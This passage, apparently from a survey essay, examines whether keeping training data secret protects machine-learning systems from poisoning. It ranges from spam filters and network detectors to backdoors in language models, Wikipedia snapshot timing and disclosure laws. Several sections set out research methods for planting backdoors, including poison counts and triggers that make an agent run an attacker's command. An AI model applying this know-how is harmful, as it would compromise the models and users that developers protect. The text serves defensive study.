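In this model, knowing more about the victim's mail lets an attacker use much shorter emails but doesn't make the attack more effective. When dictionary emails with the Usenet word list made up 2% of the messages in a training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages. A filter that ignored extremely long messages would stop this attack. The attacker would then have to guess what the victim's mail contains, so hiding the mail would be more useful.

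Wrong guesses cost him very little. The basic score of a word is

(share of spam containing it) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

Each word the attacker guesses correctly helps him far more than each word he omits hurts him. In an inbox with 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 10 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones has a score of 0.17. If the attacker sends 300 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.85. If his 300 messages leave it out, its score falls only to 0.15. This example is not from the paper, and it ignores the slight smoothing that SpamBayes applies to the scores.

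Nelson and colleagues tested attackers who could guess only some of the words in a target email, using an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 target emails. An attacker who sent 300 messages, equal to 6% of the inbox, and guessed 30% of the words in a target changed the filter's label from "legitimate" to "unsure" or "spam" for 60% of the targets. With 100 messages and half the words, the attacker changed the label for 32% of the targets. In the 2010 version of the experiment, guessing 30% of the words was also usually enough to change the label.

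### Choosing when to poison

Attackers of the network detector that Huang and colleagues later described need to know how much traffic the network is carrying. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) compared two ways of adding chaff, the useless traffic that makes a later flood look normal. They used traffic measurements recorded every five minutes on Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes.

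The uninformed attacker decides at random in each interval whether to add a fixed amount of chaff. The informed attacker adds chaff only when traffic on his link is above average, and adds more the further above average it is. Both want to create as much variation as possible with little extra traffic.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows why timing matters. Suppose traffic on a link follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400), and both attackers add an average of 10 units of chaff. If the uninformed attacker adds 20 units in a random half of the intervals, the variance rises to 500. If the informed attacker adds chaff in proportion to the excess over 100, it rises to about 1,115. The informed attacker therefore adds about seven times as much variance with the same amount of chaff.

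With 10% extra traffic, the informed attacker did nearly as well as in the results Huang and colleagues reported. Adding only 4% doubled the share of floods the detector missed, from 4% to 8%. Random chaff was less effective. An attacker who increased the poisoning gradually, so that traffic rose by only 5% a week, had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. The detector retrained every week, and each week's poison made the next week's look more normal.

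### Hiding and hardening

Suciu and colleagues also used the FAIL model to classify defences. For each of the model's four dimensions, they asked whether a defence hides something from the attacker and whether it hardens the system, meaning that it limits what an attack can do. Feature squeezing, which reduces the detail in an input, for instance by using fewer colours, can do both. It hides features if the attacker doesn't know which reduction the defender applies, and it hardens the system by removing details that an attacker could have altered.

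They classify RONI, which rejects training examples that cause errors, as a defence that hides the training data but does not harden anything. This is debatable, because RONI catches dictionary emails by the damage they do to the filter, and it would do so even if the attacker had read every message in the inbox. However, an attacker who knows which messages RONI uses for its checks can test poisoned emails on them first and send only those that will pass.

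StingRay has an optional step in which the attacker discards any poisoned example that does too much damage to his own surrogate model. RONI finished running on 97 successful attacks on the malware detector and corrected none of them. A variant that measures only the effect on the target app corrected 15%, but using it requires knowing which app the attacker is targeting. The attacker in this test knew everything. In a smaller test he had only a sample of the training set, and both versions of RONI still missed most of the poison he had designed to do little damage. RONI did catch some examples that he had judged safe, because he underestimated their effect on the full training set. Hiding the data therefore helped RONI a little, but not enough to stop the attack.

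Limiting what attackers can change was more effective in some of these tests. One system uses tweets and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker who could post tweets but not edit the databases succeeded only 6% of the time, even with full knowledge. Against a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, the attacker succeeded 63% of the time when he had more control over the features and 5% when he had less. On the photographs, however, an attacker restricted to a quarter of the pixels still succeeded 70% of the time.

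Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, hardened the network detector by changing how it measures variation. The original uses the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. Their version uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data from its median. If the traffic readings are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the median absolute deviation is 1. It stays at 1 if the attacker raises the last reading to 200, while the variance rises from 2 to about 1,600. They also changed the threshold for raising an alarm. The new detector substantially reduced the success of poisoning in a range of scenarios and performed about as well as the old one when nobody attacked. They designed it for three kinds of attacker, including one who knows all current and future traffic, so it does not depend on keeping the traffic secret.

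### Undisclosed features

Some security companies already hide features. Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector whose architecture may be public but which trains on private data from customers' computers. It combines known features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a score for the program's reputation. The researchers' results on Drebin suggest that these companies are right to hide features, since not knowing them hindered the attacker most.

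But the study only withheld part of Drebin's ordinary feature list from the attacker. It did not test a commercial detector or a reputation score. A reputation score may protect better than hiding ordinary features, because an attacker who copies a program's permissions into a harmless app does not copy its reputation. Part of this protection would remain even if he learned about the score. He might still change a reputation indirectly. In the attack on the breach predictor, for example, he can damage an organisation's reputation by sending spam that appears to come from it. Suciu and colleagues warn that secrecy does not prevent such indirect changes, and that an attacker may be able to find substitutes for hidden features. They list feature squeezing as a defence against evasion but did not test it against StingRay, so it is also unproven here.

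A defender could make hidden features more like a key by training on a random subset of a public list of features and drawing a new subset each time the detector retrains. In the Drebin test, the attacker was unaware of features the detector used. Here he would know every feature the detector might use and could spread the poison across all of them, though he would waste some on features it ignores.

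## Can secrecy protect models trained on data from the open web?

A company that trains a malware detector on its customers' files can at least decide who sees them. Developers of large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word of existing text, collect much of their training data from public websites. Developers can hide which pages they used, but anyone can read those pages and publish new ones. An attacker only has to post something and hope the developer collects it.

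Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model is trained on billions or trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the web. In post-training, smaller and usually private sets of examples teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can most easily plant poisoned data in the pre-training set, but post-training may undo its effects.

The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. If hardly anyone else uses the phrase, the unpoisoned data contains nothing about what should follow it. A backdoor attacker creates his own pattern, so he has much less reason to look at the rest of the data than Deng and colleagues' attacker, who searched the training set for a chance pattern.

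### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more clean data, up to 260 billion tokens, and some of the smaller ones trained on half or double the usual amount. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data.

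Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one and continued with the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

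For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. It held again for backdoors planted during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attacker needed.

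However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the study did not show that its pre-training backdoors survive realistic post-training. When the researchers gave the German-switching model examples that directly contradicted the backdoor, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, but a real developer would not know which behaviour to correct. The near-constant count may also not apply to attackers who want to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how that kind of damage depends on the share of poisoned data.

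### What hiding the corpus would have changed

To write the poisoned documents, an attacker needs some ordinary text and a list of tokens to pick from at random. Souly and colleagues took both from public sources. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the corpus (the collection of training text), so hiding the corpus would have made almost no difference to this attack once the poisoned documents were in it.

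Hiding the size of the corpus would not have helped either, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needed was nearly constant across the range of models tested. Attackers could prepare the same few hundred documents for any model in that range. They would have to guess how many to write only if the attack required a fixed share of the data.

Keeping the order of the training data secret works no better. In the fine-tuning experiments, poison worked best when the researchers scattered it at random, which is what happens when a developer shuffles the data. Poison concentrated at the start mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor.

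When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate ranged from 20 to 90, depending on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate can prepare for the worst case, so hiding it multiplies the number of examples needed by at most 4.5 within the range tested. The attack worked even though OpenAI does not publish the details of the service. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also reports that a few dozen poisoned examples have often been enough in work on backdoors.

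All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker first has to get it there, and secrecy can also help by making that step harder.

### Getting into the corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted by outsiders would reach a training set. They simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, instead of posting real ones.

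| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The software that extracts text from the page keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the language and quality filters | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

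We can use these figures to roughly estimate how much secrecy about the selection process would hinder an attacker, though this estimate is not in the paper. Anyone can see whether a page has a comment section, so only the last two stages can be secret. About one comment in 25 passes both. An attacker who could predict which comments would pass would need 250, while one who couldn't would need about 6,300, or roughly 25 times as many. The multiple could be larger, because a developer may also collect fewer pages than Common Crawl does. But an attacker can automate posting, so needing 25 times as many comments would only delay the attack.

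Some developers publish their filters, which lets an attacker test a text before posting it. Graf and colleagues do not determine how much an attacker could gain from such testing, so nobody has measured how much developers of closed models gain by keeping their filters private.

Getting text into the training data also doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. In another experiment, Graf and colleagues added text that praised one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the praised company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%.

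State propaganda gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl mostly missed the text of sites from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, because their pages load it with scripts that the crawler does not run. This limitation is publicly known, so the operators could have avoided the problem without learning any secret.

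Developers apply their private filters after the crawl. DFRLab got Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, to reproduce almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not get the model to reproduce text from a Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Meta may have filtered those pages out, but a model can also learn from a page without being able to reproduce it.

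### What developers say about undisclosed data

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took part in the study by Souly and colleagues. In its own account of the results, it wrote that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their data into a training set, rather than by the exact number of examples they can insert. This is close to an argument for hiding how a developer selects data, but Anthropic doesn't make that argument or present undisclosed data as a protection.

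It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for a different reason. The attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. A developer who designs a new filter after collecting the data has the same advantage as a learner that draws its random numbers late.

General security guidance also treats confidentiality separately from protection against poisoning. *Development-time threats*, by the software security organisation OWASP, recommends keeping training data confidential because it may contain company secrets or personal data. It links poisoning to integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes.

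### Attackers who know very little

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The attacker could add documents to the pre-training data but did not know the rest of that data, the model's design or anything about post-training, which used no poisoned data.

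He also did not know the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an agent obeys the trigger, using 32 public templates that did not include the real one. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. They also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one that could occur naturally in the files of a targeted organisation. The table shows how often the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, after all post-training:

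| Trigger | Poison imitates conversations | Poison states the rule in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 92.7% |

Hiding the template may partly explain why the imitated conversations did so badly. Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the template, so how much hiding it mattered is unknown. But the attacker could avoid the problem by writing prose, which needs no template. To use the ordinary trigger, he has to know what text is likely to appear on the victim's computers, which depends on how people use the agent, not on its training data.

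This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. For the results in the table, poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, although Hu and colleagues trained only one model at that level. The success rate rose with model size. For prose with the ordinary trigger, it was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

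Some attacks may depend more on knowledge of the model. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a response that never appeared in their training text by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens. They propose this as a way for dataset owners to detect when their data has been used. The method calculates gradients on a model, so an outsider without access to the real one would have to use a surrogate.

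An attacker can also bypass training. Many systems retrieve documents when a user asks a question and give both to the model. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a very small number of poisoned entries in a retrieval database can work as a backdoor. This is easier to repair than a poisoned model, because the operator can remove the entries or block the website they came from. DFRLab notes that once poison is in a model's weights, the only fix is to retrain the model.

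### Keeping the time of collection secret

Secrecy can help much more when the attacker controls a page only briefly. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied this problem on Wikipedia in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Anyone can insert false text there, but editors remove about half of all vandalism within five minutes, though slower cases raise the average to 2.5 hours. Developers usually download snapshots that Wikipedia makes at regular intervals, and a malicious edit that is present when Wikipedia copies the page stays in the snapshot permanently.

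The attacker therefore needs to know when Wikipedia will copy a given article. At the time of the study, Wikipedia started snapshots of the English edition on fixed days, copied the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and published its progress. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied, to within about 30 minutes. They estimated conservatively that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. Bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these levels, and the researchers made no edits themselves.

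One proposed countermeasure is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who knew the exact minute an article would be copied would succeed almost every time. Suppose instead that the attacker cannot predict the time, the snapshot takes 24 hours, and a malicious edit survives for 2.5 hours. The chance that Wikipedia copies the article before the edit is removed is then 2.5/24, or about 10%.

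Secrecy therefore reduces the success rate of a perfectly informed attacker by a factor of about ten. The improvement over the system that Carlini and colleagues studied would be smaller, because their predictions were not perfect. The 10% and the earlier 6.5% use different assumptions, so they don't show that a random order would increase the attacker's success rate. Spreading the snapshot over ten days would lower the chance of success to about 1%, but an attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts could raise it again.

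A random copying order is a much better secret than a hidden corpus, because Wikipedia could choose a new order for every snapshot and would have to keep it secret only until the copying was finished.

The other countermeasure, which needs no secret, is for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Even if the attacker knew the schedule, a one-day window would remove 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute window. Neither measure stops an edit that moderators fail to recognise as malicious.

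### Published lists of links

Carlini and colleagues found a related weakness in large image datasets. Many contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. The new owner can replace the images and doesn't need to know when someone will download them.

The maintainers of these datasets cannot hide the list of image URLs, because users need it to download the images. An attacker can use the same list to find which domains to buy. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. In a simulated attack on LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target made a model misclassify 60% of the targets.

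Dataset publishers can release a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the code, and the download software discards images whose hash no longer matches. Like partition aggregation, this defence needs no secret. However, it also discards images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

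Six of the datasets in the study have since added hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download tool that checks them. The check is optional for LAION-400M because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the site's snapshots, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted a random order or a delay.

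## How do the secrets leak, and what does keeping them cost?

A hidden training set has to stay secret for as long as the defender trains on it, unlike a random order for copying Wikipedia pages. Every model the defender releases also carries traces of the set. Attackers can recover some of the hidden information by probing the model, copying it, testing whether a particular record was in its training data, or comparing it with its next version.

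### What a released model gives away

Probing a classifier can expose its decision boundary or a secret key, as happened to KIDS, and probing a language model can expose its training text. *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type*, an article by Heffernan that promotes a company's private AI systems, cites a January 2026 study in which researchers got a commercial chatbot to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. That matters a great deal to a copyright holder but is of little use to a poisoner, who could have guessed that the book was in the training data.

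An attacker can copy a model by querying it. If a linear detector with d features returns a numerical score, he can recover every weight exactly with d + 1 queries, by sending one input with no features and then one input for each feature. The PDF detector with 114 keywords would take 115 queries, and Drebin, with 545,333 features, would take 545,334. If the detector returns only "accept" or "reject", he has to search for each weight, which might take ten times as many queries. For a neural network, he can train a surrogate on the real model's answers. A good copy greatly reduces the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the real one, and Demontis and colleagues found that this angle predicts how well poison transfers. But a copy does not contain the training records, so it does not make him a data-aware attacker.

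An attacker can use a membership test to find out, one record at a time, whether a model trained on records he already has. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) starts from a version in which the attacker trains 128 models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without. He then checks whether the real model's error on that record is closer to the errors of the models trained with it or those trained without it. On random CIFAR-10 photographs, the test identified 7% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others.

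Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 are in the training set. At those rates, he correctly identifies seven and wrongly flags about ten. If he loosens the test until it finds half of the real ones, the false-positive rate rises to 24%, and he gets almost 2,400 wrong records along with the 50 correct ones. In some of Deng and colleagues' experiments, knowing 20% of the training set hardly helped the attacker, so an ordinary membership test is probably of little use to a poisoner.

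An attacker can learn more by watching what changes after retraining. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of its 1,000 patients, and the average rises from 50 to 50.03 when one more patient joins. The new patient's age is 50 + 1,001 × 0.03, or about 80. The hypersphere detector leaks in the same way because its centre is an average. An attacker who adds a point on the surface and measures how far the centre moves can calculate how many training points the detector holds, and therefore how much poison he will need. If 100 records arrive together, the change reveals only their average, so a defender can reduce this leak by retraining less often on larger batches. In federated learning, the attack in *Stealth by Conformity* exploits such changes after every round.

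These methods can work only after the first model exists, so they threaten the next round of training, particularly if the defender reuses the same data.

### Poison that makes a model leak

Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker can also use poisoned data to make a model reveal more about other people's records. Their attacker adds data once, before training, and can only query the model afterwards.

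The attacker needs poison that makes the model's output on the record he is interested in depend as much as possible on whether the original was in the training set. Adding correctly labelled copies of the record would not help him, because the model would then classify it confidently either way.

An attacker who poisons a nearest-neighbour classifier can learn with certainty, from a single query, whether a target example is in the training set. The classifier labels an input by a majority vote of the k most similar training examples. With k = 5, the attacker adds two correctly labelled copies of the target, two copies with a particular wrong label, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label, then queries the target. If the original is in the training set, the five nearest examples are the original and the four exact copies, and the correct label wins by three votes to two. If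 it is not, the altered copy takes the fifth place and the wrong label wins.

Neural networks have no such clean tie-break, so Tramèr and colleagues added copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. The network learns the wrong label, and the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier that strongly pushes the network towards the correct label. For one photograph of a ship, the network's confidence in the correct label was above 99.9% whether or not it had trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies added, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the correctly labelled original was in the training data, and between 0% and 2.4% if it was not.

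The table gives the share of training images that the attacker recognised on CIFAR-10 while wrongly accusing 0.1% of the others:

| Target images | Poison | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 8 copies of each | 7% | 59% |
| The 5% that were hardest to recognise | 4 copies of each | 0.1% | 43% |
| All of another party's images | Half of the training set | 9% | 16% |

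People whose records are typical are normally least at risk from membership tests, but the second row shows that they lose most of that protection under the attack. The attack also made text much easier to extract. With 64 poisoned sentences, the attacker needed a median of 230 guesses to find a secret six-digit number in a language model's training data, compared with 9,018 without poison.

Poisoning can therefore erode the secrecy that is supposed to hinder it. But the targeted attack is an inefficient way to prepare a second attack. At eight copies per record, testing all 300 rows of the table in the Lasso example would take 2,400 poisoned rows, while 160 are enough to force a feature into that model without seeing any data. The comparison is rough because the Lasso is not a neural network, but the targeted attack looks more dangerous to the people in the data than to the accuracy of the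 next model.

Limiting the influence of each example helps against both problems. Tramèr and colleagues say differential privacy would prevent the targeted attack. They tested a simpler defence, which limits how much error one example can contribute. A moderate limit weakened the targeted attack but left the ordinary membership test effective. A very strict limit reduced the ordinary test almost to chance but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

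### Training on data that nobody else sees

Deng and colleagues give the example of hospitals that train a shared model using a cryptographic protocol called secure multiparty computation. In its simplest form, each hospital splits every number into random shares. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 30 and 8 cases of a disease and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
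|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (12 cases) | 57 | 81 | 74 |
| Hospital B (30 cases) | 45 | 9 | 76 |
| Hospital C (8 cases) | 66 | 93 | 49 |
| Published column total | 68 | 83 | 99 |

Each row adds up to the hospital's own number, but any two of the shares in it look random. Each hospital adds up the column it receives and publishes the total. The three totals add up to 250, or 50 modulo 100, the correct number of cases. Training a model consists largely of additions and multiplications, and multiplying shared numbers takes extra messages between the hospitals. In encrypted training, a computer performs these operations on encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Both methods take far more computation than training on readable data.

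This puts a dishonest hospital in roughly the data-oblivious position, at least until it sees the first finished model. But the protocol does not control which data a hospital supplies, so a dishonest one can follow every step and still submit poison. Tramèr and colleagues therefore question how useful the cryptographic guarantee is in machine learning. In their test with two parties, one labelled all its images as the same class and could then recognise half of the other party's training images with a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 24% if it had supplied honest data. Someone who controls half of the training set hardly needs this knowledge to do damage, but the leak matters to hospitals because they join such a protocol to keep their patients' records private.

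The honest hospitals also can no longer inspect what the dishonest one submits. A check such as RONI would have to run inside the protocol, on data that nobody can read.

### When the server cannot see the updates either

In federated learning, a participant's update can reveal information about its data, so many systems add secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum. The attackers in Li and colleagues' paper used the same method to hide their backdoor.

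Suppose five participants send updates of 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and 50, the last of which is poisoned. A server that sees every update can take the median, which is 1. With secure aggregation, it sees only the total, 54, and the average, 10.8, includes the full effect of the poisoned update. The established defences, including the median, compare individual updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that such defences usually assume access to raw or lightly processed updates.

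Secure aggregation does little to defend against poisoning. Participants in ordinary federated learning don't normally see one another's updates, so secure aggregation hides nothing more from a malicious participant. It makes an attack harder only if the server leaks updates or works with the attacker. It also requires extra computation and communication. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) found that this overhead grew further when the protocol had to withstand participants who break its rules.

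One way to keep both properties is to judge only the combined model. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), participants measure and report the combined model's error on their own data. The server uses these reports to update each participant's reputation and picks those with the best reputations for the next round, so it never needs an individual update. But this method probably shares RONI's weakness against poison aimed at a single future input.

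Another option is to divide the participants into groups and reveal one sum per group, so that the server can compare the sums. *DSFL* (2025) combines group-based secure aggregation with two servers. Smaller groups hide each member less, but larger groups are more likely to contain an attacker. With random groups of five, about 90% of groups have no attackers if 2% of participants are malicious, but only about a third have none if 20% are.

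Zero-knowledge proofs allow more detailed checks. They let a participant convince others that a hidden update satisfies a rule, such as a limit on its length, without revealing anything else about it. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) checks each update's size and direction. In a test, five faulty participants submitted 500 updates designed to look legitimate, and the two checks rejected 481 of them. Many of these updates were meant to stall training, for example by replaying an earlier update with small changes, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against backdoors.

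Proofs of complicated calculations are slow, which limits what a defender can check. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) therefore restricts its detector to steps that are quick to prove. The detector scored a perfect 1.0 on five attacks, including label flipping. On a sixth, Min-sum, its score fell from about 0.91 to 0.81 as the attackers' share rose from 10% to 40%. Min-sum keeps malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other. Another defence lost less accuracy on average, but it uses calculations that are impractical to prove.

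Participants must know a rule to prove that they followed it. Checks that require such proof therefore can't easily use a secret test like the one Cheng and colleagues proposed, and an attacker can design his updates to pass.

### What developers have to disclose

Developers who want to hide their training data also face disclosure laws. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain. Some entries could interest a poisoner:

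| Subject | What the provider publishes | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the text data | One of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | The exact size and mix |
| Large public datasets | A name and a link | Which records it kept |
| Its own web crawling | The crawlers' names, the months of collection, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains and the individual pages |
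| Filtering | A general description of how it removes illegal content | How it selects data to improve the model |

The list of domains is probably the most useful entry for an attacker. It names sites whose content reached the training set, so he could concentrate his comments there. Small companies have to list only 5% of their domains, or 1,000 if that is fewer. A developer that relies on Common Crawl can name it as a public dataset without listing its domains. The months of collection are too imprecise for timing an attack to a Wikipedia snapshot, and the summary is due only when the model goes on sale, after the developer has collected the data. The notice says that it deliberately keeps details of how providers curate their data confidential. By the rough estimate in the previous section, hiding those details might make an attacker post 25 times as many comments.

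The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Few companies complied at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It scored the summary for the Swiss model Apertus at 93% for transparency and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 at 33%.

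On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies without published summaries received one. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke of about 20 requests on copyright and training data.

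California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that the public can use. The text published by FindLaw (2025) requires a high-level summary covering twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. It does not require developers to disclose the data or the filters. Systems whose sole purpose is security are exempt, and a malware detector that only classifies files is unlikely to count as generative AI anyway. The law therefore barely affects the kind of system for which Suciu and colleagues found secrecy most useful.

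xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to stop California from enforcing the law. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 5 March 2026 because the company had not shown that it was likely to win. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI's reported arguments concern free speech and intellectual property, not poisoning.

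### Is it better to hide the data or to open it?

Deng and colleagues describe a selfish reason for companies to keep people's data private. This matters because companies otherwise have little incentive to do so. Privacy usually makes data less useful or more expensive to work with, and companies bear that burden rather than the people whose data is protected.

The case for openness is that outsiders find problems that a developer misses or would rather not mention. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point to the researchers who discovered child sexual abuse images in a widely used image dataset, which they could do only because they could inspect it. Those images were illegal content rather than poison, but other examples are closer to poisoning. DFRLab could count the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl because the archive is public. Carlini and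 colleagues found the expired domains in image datasets by reading the published lists, and several maintainers then added hashes.

Secrecy also makes results harder to check. DFRLab could not tell whether Meta had filtered out the Russian pages that Llama failed to reproduce. Researchers who want to know how well a closed model's filters work against poisoned data have to build substitutes, which may differ from the real filters.

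Open data does not guarantee that anyone will find the poison. A reader would have to come across Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents among many millions, and might not recognise poison like that in *Phantom Transfer* even after reading it.

How much protection a developer loses by publishing the training data depends on whether attackers need to see it. Attackers mostly don't need to see the data for a language model trained on the web, so publishing the corpus would help them little, and it is more useful to hide the selection filters. Patient records have to stay private whatever the effect on poisoning, and an attacker who could read them might gain a lot if the table has few rows and very many features.

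A possible compromise is to let an auditor inspect the data confidentially. The AI Office can already demand documentation from providers and run its own evaluations of their models. But when it supervises the training summaries, it does not check whether particular content was in the training data, so it is unlikely to find poison that way.
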